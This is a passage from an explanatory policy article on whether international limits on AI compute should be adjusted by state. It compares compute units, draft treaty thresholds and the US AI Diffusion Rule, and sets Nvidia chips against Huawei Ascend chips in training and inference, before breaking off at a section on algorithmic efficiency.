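# Equal compute quotas, unequal chips and algorithms: whether limits on AI compute should be adjusted by state

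## What is a compute quota, and why can equal quotas be unequal?

A compute quota is a limit, set by international agreement, on the computing power that a state or firm may own or use for artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" is short for computing power, the arithmetic that specialized chips perform when developers build and run AI models. No such agreement is in force, but calls in 2026 to slow the most advanced AI development raise the questions of what a quota would count and whether the same number would restrict every signatory equally.

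Equal compute quotas probably would not give two states equally strong AI. Their AI could differ quite a lot in strength if one state has chips that get more work done, or knows training methods that produce a stronger model from the same amount of arithmetic. How much of this inequality remains depends on the unit the drafters choose for the quota.

### What AI developers use compute for

An AI model is a program made of mathematical operations, and its behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that runs export controls, describes how training sets these weights. A new model produces meaningless output. In training, developers feed it large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm repeatedly evaluates the output and adjusts the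 weights to improve it. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of chips and several months or more. Developers decide at the start how many operations to use, and call that number the compute budget.

Inference, the use of the finished model, also takes computing operations, so a firm with more chips can serve more people, run more copies of a model at once, or let each copy reason for longer before it answers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) treat this longer reasoning as an early sign that capability may come to depend less on enormous training runs. A quota on chips restricts both training and inference, while a limit on training operations doesn't restrict inference.

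Compute appeals to regulators partly because it tracks capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the number of operations used to train a model as "a reasonable proxy" for its performance, because more compute goes with better performance when the model's architecture stays fixed. But in the same regulation, the bureau accepted that equal compute does not give equal capability. It explained that the best openly published models trailed the best proprietary ones partly because proprietary advances in algorithms let their owners get more capability from the same compute.

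The other attraction is that inspectors can track chips in ways they can't track algorithms. Chips are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers need. The paper also cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Large installations are hard to hide because 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment.

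### The units

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of work done, and FLOP/s measures how fast a chip does it. The two are easy to confuse, which makes comparisons between limits invalid, because a limit in FLOP restricts a project while a limit in FLOP/s restricts equipment.

Operations also differ in precision. A chip can calculate with numbers 16 bits long, or with coarser 8-bit numbers at (typically) twice the speed, so a bare FLOP/s figure means little until one knows the number format. US export controls deal with this through total processing performance, or TPP:

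TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

The formula includes the 2 because each multiply-accumulate step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The H100, the usual reference chip, performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers, its speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is unchanged. An H100-equivalent is 15,840 TPP, and a chip rated at 7,920 counts as half of one.

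A quota could also count chips regardless of type, chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they run), or the megawatts that data centers draw.

TPP leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Scher and colleagues know this but still use H100-equivalents, because they think operations per second are the most important specification. US regulators seem less willing to rely on TPP alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for some sales to China, but only of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data) below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

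### From a quota to a capability

Four quantities stand between a stock of chips and the strength of the model that comes out. They multiply:

effective compute = peak performance × time × utilization × algorithmic efficiency

Peak performance is the FLOP/s on the specification sheet, summed over all the chips. Time is how long they run. Utilization is the share of peak performance used for useful model calculations; the rest is lost to waiting for memory or other chips and to recovering from failures. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given number of operations, relative to some reference developer or date.

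An invented example shows how equal quotas can be unequal. One state uses 50,000 H100s to train a model for 60 days at 40% utilization, performing about 10²⁶ operations at 16-bit precision. A second state trains for the same period on other chips that add up to 50,000 H100-equivalents, but it reaches only 30% utilization, and its methods need twice as many operations for the same result. It performs about 0.77 × 10²⁶ operations, which achieve what the first state could with 0.38 × 10²⁶. Both states have used their equal quotas in full, but the second has less than two-fifths of the first's effective compute. Its model will be worse, though not necessarily only two-fifths as good, because capability does not rise in proportion to compute.

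Which terms a quota fixes depends on its unit. A quota in H100-equivalents fixes peak performance but not the other three terms. A quota in H100-equivalent hours also fixes time. A cap on training operations fixes the product of all the terms except algorithmic efficiency, which no unit in use covers.

| What the quota counts | Gap between chips | Gap between algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Total training operations (FLOP) | Largely disappears; differences in time, cost and number format remain | Survives |
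| Peak performance (FLOP/s, TPP, H100-equivalents) | Shrinks; the unit allows for peak speed but not for utilization | Survives |
| Number of chips | Survives in full | Survives |
| Chip-hours | Survives in full; only running time is equal | Survives |
| Megawatts | Survives as a difference in operations per watt | Survives |

Total operations is the most even-handed unit as far as hardware goes. If each side may spend 10²⁵ FLOP, the side with weaker chips buys more of them or waits longer, and pays a bigger electricity bill, but it gets to the same count in the end. Poor utilization slows it down without shrinking its allowance. (Waiting is still a real cost if the other side is using the time to do something else.)

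Number format is a smaller complication. Scher and colleagues would count operations either at their 16-bit equivalent or at face value, whichever total is higher. A 32-bit operation then presumably counts as two, while an 8-bit operation still counts as one, so nobody can get more operations out of an allowance by switching to lower-precision numbers. An owner of chips with fast 8-bit arithmetic would only use up the allowance sooner.

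Megawatts are an appealing unit for a quota because a utility meter can measure them. But a megawatt quota allows more computation to the side whose chips perform more operations per watt, and that advantage grows with every new generation of chips that only one side can buy.

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a fixed level of capability threefold each year. At that rate, a developer whose algorithms are a year behind gets a third as much out of any quota, whatever unit it is measured in. The same trend loosens the quota for everyone, since 10²⁴ operations two years from now would achieve as much as 9 × 10²⁴ today. Progress is also uneven: according to the estimate, the transformer architecture, which underlies current language models, alone produced a 7.2-fold saving.

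### What the draft agreements propose

Most existing drafts do not contain quotas in the sense used here. They contain thresholds, which are lines that nobody may cross.

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the most detailed. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. To make this enforceable, it would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed that limit, as would one CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's large AI system. Scher and colleagues describe all these thresholds as best guesses.

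The chain above connects the two kinds of limit. The cluster limit is meant to make an illegal run on unmonitored hardware hopelessly slow. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full peak speed, or five years at 40% utilization, to perform 10²⁴ 16-bit operations. But at 40% utilization they could pass the lower threshold of 10²² operations in under three weeks, so the cluster limit protects the prohibition much better than it protects the monitoring requirement.

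Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four specify thresholds, while the other four deal with verification and leave the number open. The strict limit on a training run is 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ both in *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and in a proposal by Anthony Aguirre. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, a gap equal to more than six years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre also cap the speed of equipment, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s respectively, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s working at 16-bit precision. An earlier draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil, from 2023, also proposes one global compute cap, above which nobody may develop AI systems.

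The thresholds in the comparison apply to each run or each cluster, whoever owns it, and none is an allotment to a particular state. They do not limit how many permitted runs a state may carry out, so a state with ten times the chips can do ten times as many and learn more from them. A quota divides a total among the parties. Its drafters have to decide how much each party gets, and whether an allotment that China fills with Huawei Ascend chips equals one that the United States fills with Nvidia chips. The drafters of a pure FLOP threshold can mostly avoid the second question.

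A compute limit has to account for algorithms, because a developer with better methods gets a better model at the limit. Scher and colleagues respond to algorithmic progress in general, by restricting research and by letting a technical body revise the thresholds, subject to a US or Chinese veto. Neither measure distinguishes between developers with better and worse methods. One provision might unintentionally narrow the gap. Runs in the monitored band could use only techniques on a common whitelist, so if the leading developers' methods were added to the list, other developers could presumably use them too. It is unclear whether any leading developer would submit its best methods on those terms.

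### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US came closer than any other government to setting country quotas in a common unit with its AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 export regulation that contains the account of training given above. The Bureau of Industry and Security divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, faced no national cap. Existing restrictions stayed in place for Macau, China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and officials would refuse licenses by default. Every remaining country got the same allocation of advanced chips, a cumulative total of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027.

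Dividing that by 15,840 gives just under 49,900 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the rule, rounded this to 50,000 advanced GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100). The cap did not depend on a country's size, so India and Malta had the same one.

The caps were flexible in practice. A customer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using any of the national allocation. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its country's cap doubled. Companies that passed a security review received their own allocations, which did not count against the host country's, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. These adjustments depended on trust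 or the size of an order. The bureau did not adjust for the skill of the people who would use the chips, and it accounted for differences between chips only to the extent that TPP measures them.

The bureau tied the company allocations to capability. It estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need, and set each approved national company's allocation about twelve months behind that estimate. The allocation was scheduled to rise eightfold, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, while the country cap stayed fixed. On the bureau's forecast, the country cap would be a quarter larger than a cluster one year behind the frontier at the start, but less than a sixth the size of one by 2027. A fixed quota therefore becomes stricter every year as the frontier moves, at least for a country that wants to keep up.

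The cap applied to equipment. The rule separately controlled the weights of unpublished models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. A country could reach that level in about two months by putting its whole allocation into one cluster, as in the worked example above.

The rule is a limited precedent. It was a unilateral export control, not negotiated with the countries it capped. It counted licensed exports of chips under US jurisdiction, so it would not have counted any hardware outside that jurisdiction.

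It also never operated as planned. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced its withdrawal in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The bureau complained of burdens on US companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded to "second-tier status". But the rule was still legally in effect a year later, and officials had merely stopped enforcing it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. Gayed's investment newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) dates the formal repeal to late 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes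 a regulation in force since 19 November that restores the earlier license requirements and extends them to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security set a different sort of cap in its January 2026 policy on chips of the Nvidia H200 class. Exporters had to certify that total shipments of a product to China and Macau would not exceed half of what US customers had received of that product. Because this quota compares shipments of the same product, it needs no conversion ratio between chips.

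## How much more does a quota buy on Nvidia chips than on Huawei chips?

A quota that covers several makes of chip needs a conversion ratio, which is the number of chips of one type that count as one chip of another. According to their specification sheets, 6.75 of Huawei's newest Ascend chips match one B300, the Nvidia chip they compete with in 2026. In actual use, the number is probably about three for running finished models (inference) and eight to ten for training very large ones, though both figures are estimates and the training figure is less certain. A quota in H100-equivalents follows the specification sheets, so it would give an owner of Ascend chips somewhat less capacity for training very large models, and much more for inference, than an owner of B300s with the same quota.

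### The chips on paper

Huawei's best chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR has slower memory that is easier to obtain, and Huawei intends it for the stage of inference when a model processes the prompt. The 950DT, which Huawei planned to ship in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for the stage when the model generates its answer.

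The table lists these chips alongside Nvidia's H100 (2022) and B300 (2025). The figures come from Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison of the two companies and from Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025). One petaFLOP/s is 1,000 trillion operations per second.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
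| 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 0.75 | – | – | 0.99 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | not native | 1 | 1 | 1.98 | about 5 |
| 4-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | not native | 2 | 2 | not native | 13.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 | 3.3 | 8 |
| Rated power (watts) | 700 | – | – | 700 | 1,200 |
| Price | – | – | $20,000 (assumed) | $44,000 at launch | about $40,000 |

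The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as either version of the 950 at 4-bit precision, but only about five times as fast at 8-bit, because Nvidia gave it unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. A chip's TPP is normally the same in every format, but the B300's is 40,000 at 16-bit precision and 54,000 at 4-bit, which makes it equivalent to either 2.5 or 3.4 H100s. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds to calculate H100-equivalents, so it gets the lower number. If a treaty set quotas in H100-equivalents without specifying the precision, the parties could disagree about whether to count a B300 at the lower figure or at the higher one, which is about a third more.

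Measured in TPP, a quota would also allow 50% more of Huawei's 950 than of its older 910C, because the 950 has a TPP of 8,000 and the 910C about 12,000. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that argues for keeping US export controls, McGuire took the lower TPP as a possible sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make advanced chips. Epoch AI's explanation is similar but more specific. The 910C has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimeters each, many of them reportedly from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei has to get the 950's silicon mostly from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, where large pieces are more likely to contain a defect, and it reduced each piece to about 400 square millimeters.

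The gap is much smaller in memory bandwidth, where the B300 has only twice as much as the 950DT. It also narrows when the chips are compared per dollar, although Huawei has published no authoritative price for the 950DT and Epoch AI had to assume one. At the assumed price of $20,000, a dollar spent on 950DTs buys less than a third as much 4-bit arithmetic as a dollar spent on B300s, but the same amount of memory bandwidth.

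Energy efficiency depends on the chip generation. Per joule, the H100 is rated for 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations, the 910C for 1.1 trillion and the B300 for 2.1 trillion. The 910C compares less well when the power draw of the whole installation is counted. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 16,000 Ascends in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems draw about 23 megawatts, which is 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or 1.9 per H100-equivalent. A large H100 installation draws one kilowatt per chip, so a quota in megawatts would give the owner of 910Cs roughly half as much rated computing as the owner of H100s. The 950DT appears to have closed most of this gap for inference. In the paper's model, it uses about as much energy per token (a word or piece of a word) as Nvidia's GB300, which is the B300 sold in racks of 72 with Nvidia's own processors.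 The 910C uses about three times as much.

All of these ratios will change. Epoch AI expects the gap in rated arithmetic speed to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. McGuire puts the gap at 5 times in late 2025 and 17 times by the second half of 2027. Their agreement is not very strong evidence, because both forecasts rely on the companies' published roadmaps, and Nvidia and Huawei could both miss their dates.

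### Why chips fall short of their rated speed

A chip reaches its rated speed only while its arithmetic units have data to work on. In training, thousands of chips must also exchange results at every step, so each chip is idle much of the time.

In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute recorded where this time went on a cluster of 910Cs. They were post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which means training it further after its main training had finished. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights. It sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or "experts", which reduces arithmetic but increases traffic between chips. Before the engineers tuned the system, communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent executing programs.

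Limited memory caused much of that traffic. The engineers had 64 GB per device (evidently half of a 910C, which has two dies and 128 GB). With a straightforward arrangement, they would have had to split each layer of the model across four devices, which must then constantly combine their partial results. These exchanges, together with those that synchronize copies of the model, made up nearly half of all communication time. Routing tokens to experts, usually the suspected bottleneck in such models, took less than 15% because Huawei's system has fast links.

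Ordinary matrix multiplications kept the chip's matrix units more than 90% busy. But DeepSeek-V4 also uses sparse attention, which reads only selected parts of a long text, and the programs for it took about a quarter of the computing time. The arithmetic units sat mostly idle while these programs moved scattered pieces of data, so a chip with twice the rated FLOP/s would have run them hardly any faster.

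Nvidia's customers face the same problems in different proportions. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that routing tokens to experts can take up to 60% of training time for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, without optimization. H100s have fast connections only within groups of eight, so Nvidia's engineers had to run this traffic at the same time as other work. On the later GB200, which has 72 chips on one fast network, all the experts fit inside the rack, and the main bottleneck became the CPUs that assign work to the chips.

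Huawei competes best on networking. CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips, each of which can send 0.4 terabytes per second to any other. An Nvidia rack joins 72 Blackwell chips at 0.9 terabytes per second, but the speed drops ninefold once data leaves the rack. Huawei's next system is supposed to connect 8,192 chips at a nominal 1 terabyte per second each. Epoch AI points out that this is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of that congestion.

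Huawei's software is a bigger weakness. Developers program Nvidia chips through CUDA, which has been refined for more than fifteen years, and Ascends through Huawei's much younger CANN. Blablová and Rahman describe complaints of bugs, crashes and poor documentation. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Software makes a large difference even on the same hardware. In a test Epoch AI cites, the same GB300 rack, at the same speed for each user, produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. That difference is as large as most estimates of the gap between an Nvidia chip and an Ascend.

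### Utilization in published training runs

Chinese developers have raised utilization on Ascends considerably. In *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's Pangu team reported 30.0% utilization when training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascends, up from a baseline of 18.9% on 4,000. Part of the gain came from fitting the model to the chip. The team simulated about 10,000 possible designs and picked one with layers wide enough to keep the Ascend's arithmetic units busy. It also rearranged the communication between chips, moved some data out to ordinary memory and redistributed experts to even out the load.

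The Shenzhen engineers achieved a larger increase, from 11.67% to 34.22%. They halved the number of devices sharing a layer, overlapped data transfers with computation, and fused many tiny programs into larger ones. They also built an AI agent to rewrite the slowest programs.

Nvidia's engineers reported operations per second instead of utilization, so the Nvidia percentages below are their results divided by each chip's rated peak in the same number format. Ascend chips older than the 950 don't natively support 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the two Ascend runs presumably used 16-bit numbers.

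| Training run | Chips | Format | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 6,000 Ascends | 16-bit | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (post-training) | Ascend 910C | 16-bit | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 256 H100s | 16-bit | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB200s | 16-bit | 34–38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 H100s | 8-bit | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 GB300s | 8-bit | about 25% |

On this evidence, well-tuned Ascends reach about the same share of their peak performance as Nvidia chips do, at least with 16-bit numbers. This is surprising, because analysts often say that Nvidia's software delivers higher utilization. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Nvidia's engineers forced an even load on every expert, which real training doesn't guarantee. The Pangu run also used many more chips than any of the Nvidia runs, and keeping chips busy usually gets harder as clusters grow.

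The tuning makes more difference than the table shows. At 34% utilization, a 910C performs about 257 trillion useful operations per second. An H100 manages 368 trillion on DeepSeek-V3, so it is worth about 1.4 of the tuned 910Cs. At the untuned utilization of 11.67%, one H100 is worth more than four 910Cs. Only the Huawei-side software differs between the two comparisons, so a ratio written into a treaty annex would reflect how well programmers had tuned that software at the time.

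Neither figure includes time lost to breakdowns. Published utilization generally describes a system that is running normally, but a training run that lasts for weeks also loses time to failed chips, restarts and reloading saved progress. When one machine fails, every chip sits idle, so large clusters lose the most time.

### The LongCat run

The largest test of Chinese chips so far came from Meituan, best known for food delivery. In July 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights, about 48 billion of which are active for each token. Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026) called it the first model of its size trained entirely on domestic chips, and reported that the cluster had 50,000 of them. Meituan's model card for *LongCat-2.0* says training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and never had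 to go back to an earlier saved state.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked whether the account is plausible. The common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token gives about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. If the cluster used Huawei's older 910B chips at the 30% utilization of the Pangu run, it would need about 20 days of uninterrupted work. Allowing for the cluster to be productive only 40% to 75% of the time, they estimate about 33 days in total. Meituan has not disclosed the actual duration, utilization or failure rate. Its model card gives only "millions of accelerator-hours", which is too vague to test the estimate.

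Meituan did not name the chip either. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham inferred that it was the 910B because Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80 GB H800, which seems to rule out the 128 GB 910C. That inference may be wrong, because the Shenzhen engineers treated a 910C as having 64 GB and Meituan could have counted the same way. Meituan also grouped its machines into units of up to 48. If each machine had eight chips, a unit of 48 would have 384 chips, the same number as a CloudMatrix 384, which uses 910Cs.

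Whether Meituan's 50,000 chips are 910Bs or halves of 910Cs hardly affects the compute estimate, because half a 910C has the same rated speed as a 910B. The cluster comes to about 19,000 H100-equivalents either way. But the difference would matter a lot for a quota that counts chips, since the same cluster might count as 25,000 chips if each 910C counts as one.

The finished model is good but not among the best. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reported that it beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on two programming benchmarks and lost to Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham rank it lower, near Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. LongCat is therefore solid evidence that a developer can complete a large training run on Chinese chips, but it is of little use for estimating the conversion ratio because the numbers needed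 to calculate it are missing.

### Four to one

According to a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in a question-and-answer session that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he described as equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham compared this four-to-one ratio with their own model and found that the ratio fits some jobs much better than others.

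| What the ratio compares | Ascend 950DTs per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Inference (modeled) | 2.9–3.3 |
| Rated arithmetic in equal number formats | about 5 |
| Training the largest models (modeled) | 8–10 |

Nvidia's advantage is smaller for inference because a model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, doing little arithmetic each time. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed, and bandwidth is where the Ascend is closest to Nvidia. The closest available check is a public test in which a 72-chip GB300 rack processed about 79 billion tokens a day. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham scaled their estimates for Ascends down to realistic conditions and concluded that one B300 does the inference work of three to five Ascends. The test conditions favored Nvidia, and Ascend performance is still estimated rather than measured,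 so anything in that range seems possible, including Liang's estimate of four to one.

The training ratio deserves more caution. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham applied their model to a training run the size of Kimi K3's, a large Chinese model from Moonshot AI. They estimate that the run took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They find that 50,000 GB300s could theoretically finish it in about five days, while 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. These times imply that the GB300s sustain about 22% of their 8-bit peak, including all interruptions, and the 950DTs about 11%. So a factor of five in the ratio comes from the chips' rated speeds, and the remaining factor of two comes from an assumption that Ascend clusters sustain half as large a share of their rated speed.

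The published runs show a smaller difference. The GB300 measured 1,233 trillion operations per second on DeepSeek-V3, 4.8 times the tuned 910C's 257 trillion. Breakdowns could account for the rest. DeepSeek's failure with R2 suggests that they are a serious problem on Ascends, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training. Eight to ten times is a plausible estimate, but it depends on downtime figures that Meituan and Huawei have not released.

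A developer's overall ratio also depends on how it divides its compute. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and it takes most of the time. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also think the final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into developing a model. The larger the share of compute a developer uses for work that resembles inference, the closer its ratio gets to three.

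### Equal quotas of 100,000 H100-equivalents

Suppose two states each receive a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.584 billion TPP, and the agreement counts each chip in its best number format. One state fills its quota with B300s and the other with Ascend 950DTs. A B300 counts as 54,000 TPP and an Ascend as 8,000, so the first state can have about 29,000 B300s and the second 198,000 Ascends.

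| | State with B300s | State with Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 29,000 | 198,000 |
| Cost of chips | $1.2 billion | $4 billion (assumed price) |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 235,000 | 792,000 |
| Time to train a model the size of Kimi K3 | 8.5 days | 12 days |
| Inference capacity (first state = 1) | 1 | 2.0–2.3 |

The quota gives the second state 6.75 Ascends for every B300 in the first, so the remaining inequality is the ratio in actual use divided by 6.75. The quota's unit understates the B300's advantage in training, where one B300 does the work of 8 to 10 Ascends, and this leaves the first state with 1.2 to 1.5 times the capacity of the second. It overstates the advantage in inference, where the ratio is only 2.9 to 3.3, so the second state has about twice the capacity of the first.

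The inference result holds up well. Even if it takes five Ascends to match one B300, the pessimistic end of the range, the second state would still be 1.35 times ahead. This follows almost directly from the bandwidth row of the table, since the quota counts arithmetic but not memory bandwidth. The training result could easily change. If the second state filled its quota with 910Cs, it could own about 132,000, or 4.5 for each B300. That would leave it nearly even if one B300 matches 4.8 of them, as measured, but about twofold behind if one matches 8 to 10, as modeled.

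The results also depend on the number format. If the agreement used 8-bit speeds, as Epoch AI does, the first state could own about 40,000 B300s. The second state's training deficit would grow to a factor of 1.6 to 2, and its inference lead would shrink to a factor of 1.5 to 1.7.

Changing the conversion ratio could fix one of these errors but not both. A ratio of nine Ascends per B300 would make the two states about equal in training but give the owner of Ascends three times the inference capacity. A ratio of three would make them equal in inference but leave the owner of Ascends with about a third of the training capacity. A quota that counted chips one for one would be far cruder, putting the state with B300s about three times ahead in inference and eight to ten times ahead in training.

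### How many chips Huawei can make

A quota restricts a state only if the state could otherwise exceed it, and a state that relies on Huawei might not be able to. Filling the 100,000 H100-equivalent quota with 950DTs would take more than 60% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Filling it with B300s would take 29,000 chips, about half a percent of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The supply of memory limits Huawei's production. Half of the Ascends are 950PRs, which Huawei designed to work without high-bandwidth memory. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, which use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or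 obtained through smuggling. The remaining 320,000 or so are 950DTs, but Chinese factories can supply memory for only 240,000 of them.

If we count only the 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia's output in 2026 is nearly 200 times Huawei's in arithmetic but 71 times in memory bandwidth. This count leaves out the 950PRs, although their memory could well be Chinese too, so the figure of 200 reflects the supply of one scarce component more than Huawei's whole output. Whether we measure arithmetic or bandwidth therefore changes the ratio by almost a factor of three for entire national industries, much as it does for single chips.

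Epoch AI expects the gap to shrink by 2028 to about 100 times in arithmetic and 32 times in bandwidth, still counting only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Less of the gap will come from Huawei's shortage of memory and more from its weaker chips. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory to build with in 2026, but should have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to nine times. Weak chips are a harder problem for Huawei than a memory shortage, which more factories can fix.

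Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with the Ascend 960 in late 2027, and again with the 970 in late 2028. It can't get much of that speed from smaller transistors, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. So Huawei has to use larger pieces of silicon or put more of them in each package, and both make defects more costly. If the plan succeeds, the 970 will come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200 appeared.

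In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It intends to practice on phone chips first and bring the technique to its Ascend line in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips, with denser transistors, in 2028. Any conversion ratio that negotiators agreed on in 2026 would be out of date well before then.

Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Biren, Kunlunxin and Moore Threads, also supply AI chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put Cambricon's shipments at about 142,000 chips in 2025. A national quota would presumably count all of these together with the Ascends, but a developer can't combine them in a single training run, because they use different software, networks and number formats. It can save its Ascends for the main run and give each other make a separate job, such as serving users or running small experiments.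 So if one state has a single kind of chip and another has six, the largest models they can train could differ even when their totals in H100-equivalents are the same.

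## How far apart are developers' algorithms, and does the gap last?

No unit of compute corrects for differences between developers' algorithms, and no developer has published the figures needed to measure the gap directly. Estimates usually convert the number of months by which one developer trails another into operations. By this method, a developer three months behind would need about 1.6 times as many operations for the same result, and one nine months behind would need about 3.8 times as many. These factors are often too high for a developer that is also short of chips, and the best Chinese developers may be nearly as efficient as the leading US ones. Particular methods spread within months, but the leaders keep finding new ones and have far more compute to search with, so some gap would probably remain under a quota.

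### What algorithmic efficiency includes

The term "algorithms" is slightly misleading, because much of the efficiency comes from data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* instead uses "software" for everything that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. This includes the model's architecture and its training recipe, meaning the optimization algorithm, its settings, and the balance between model size and the amount of text. It also includes choosing and cleaning the text, and better post-training, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason through problems and use tools.

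Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Their architectures don't look different enough to explain that. Meanwhile, developers replaced raw web pages with filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they cared about. One supplier of training data, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

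A lagging developer can copy an architecture from a paper, but a good dataset takes money and labor to build, so the developer could know exactly what its rival did and still be unable to afford to catch up.

### How fast algorithms improve

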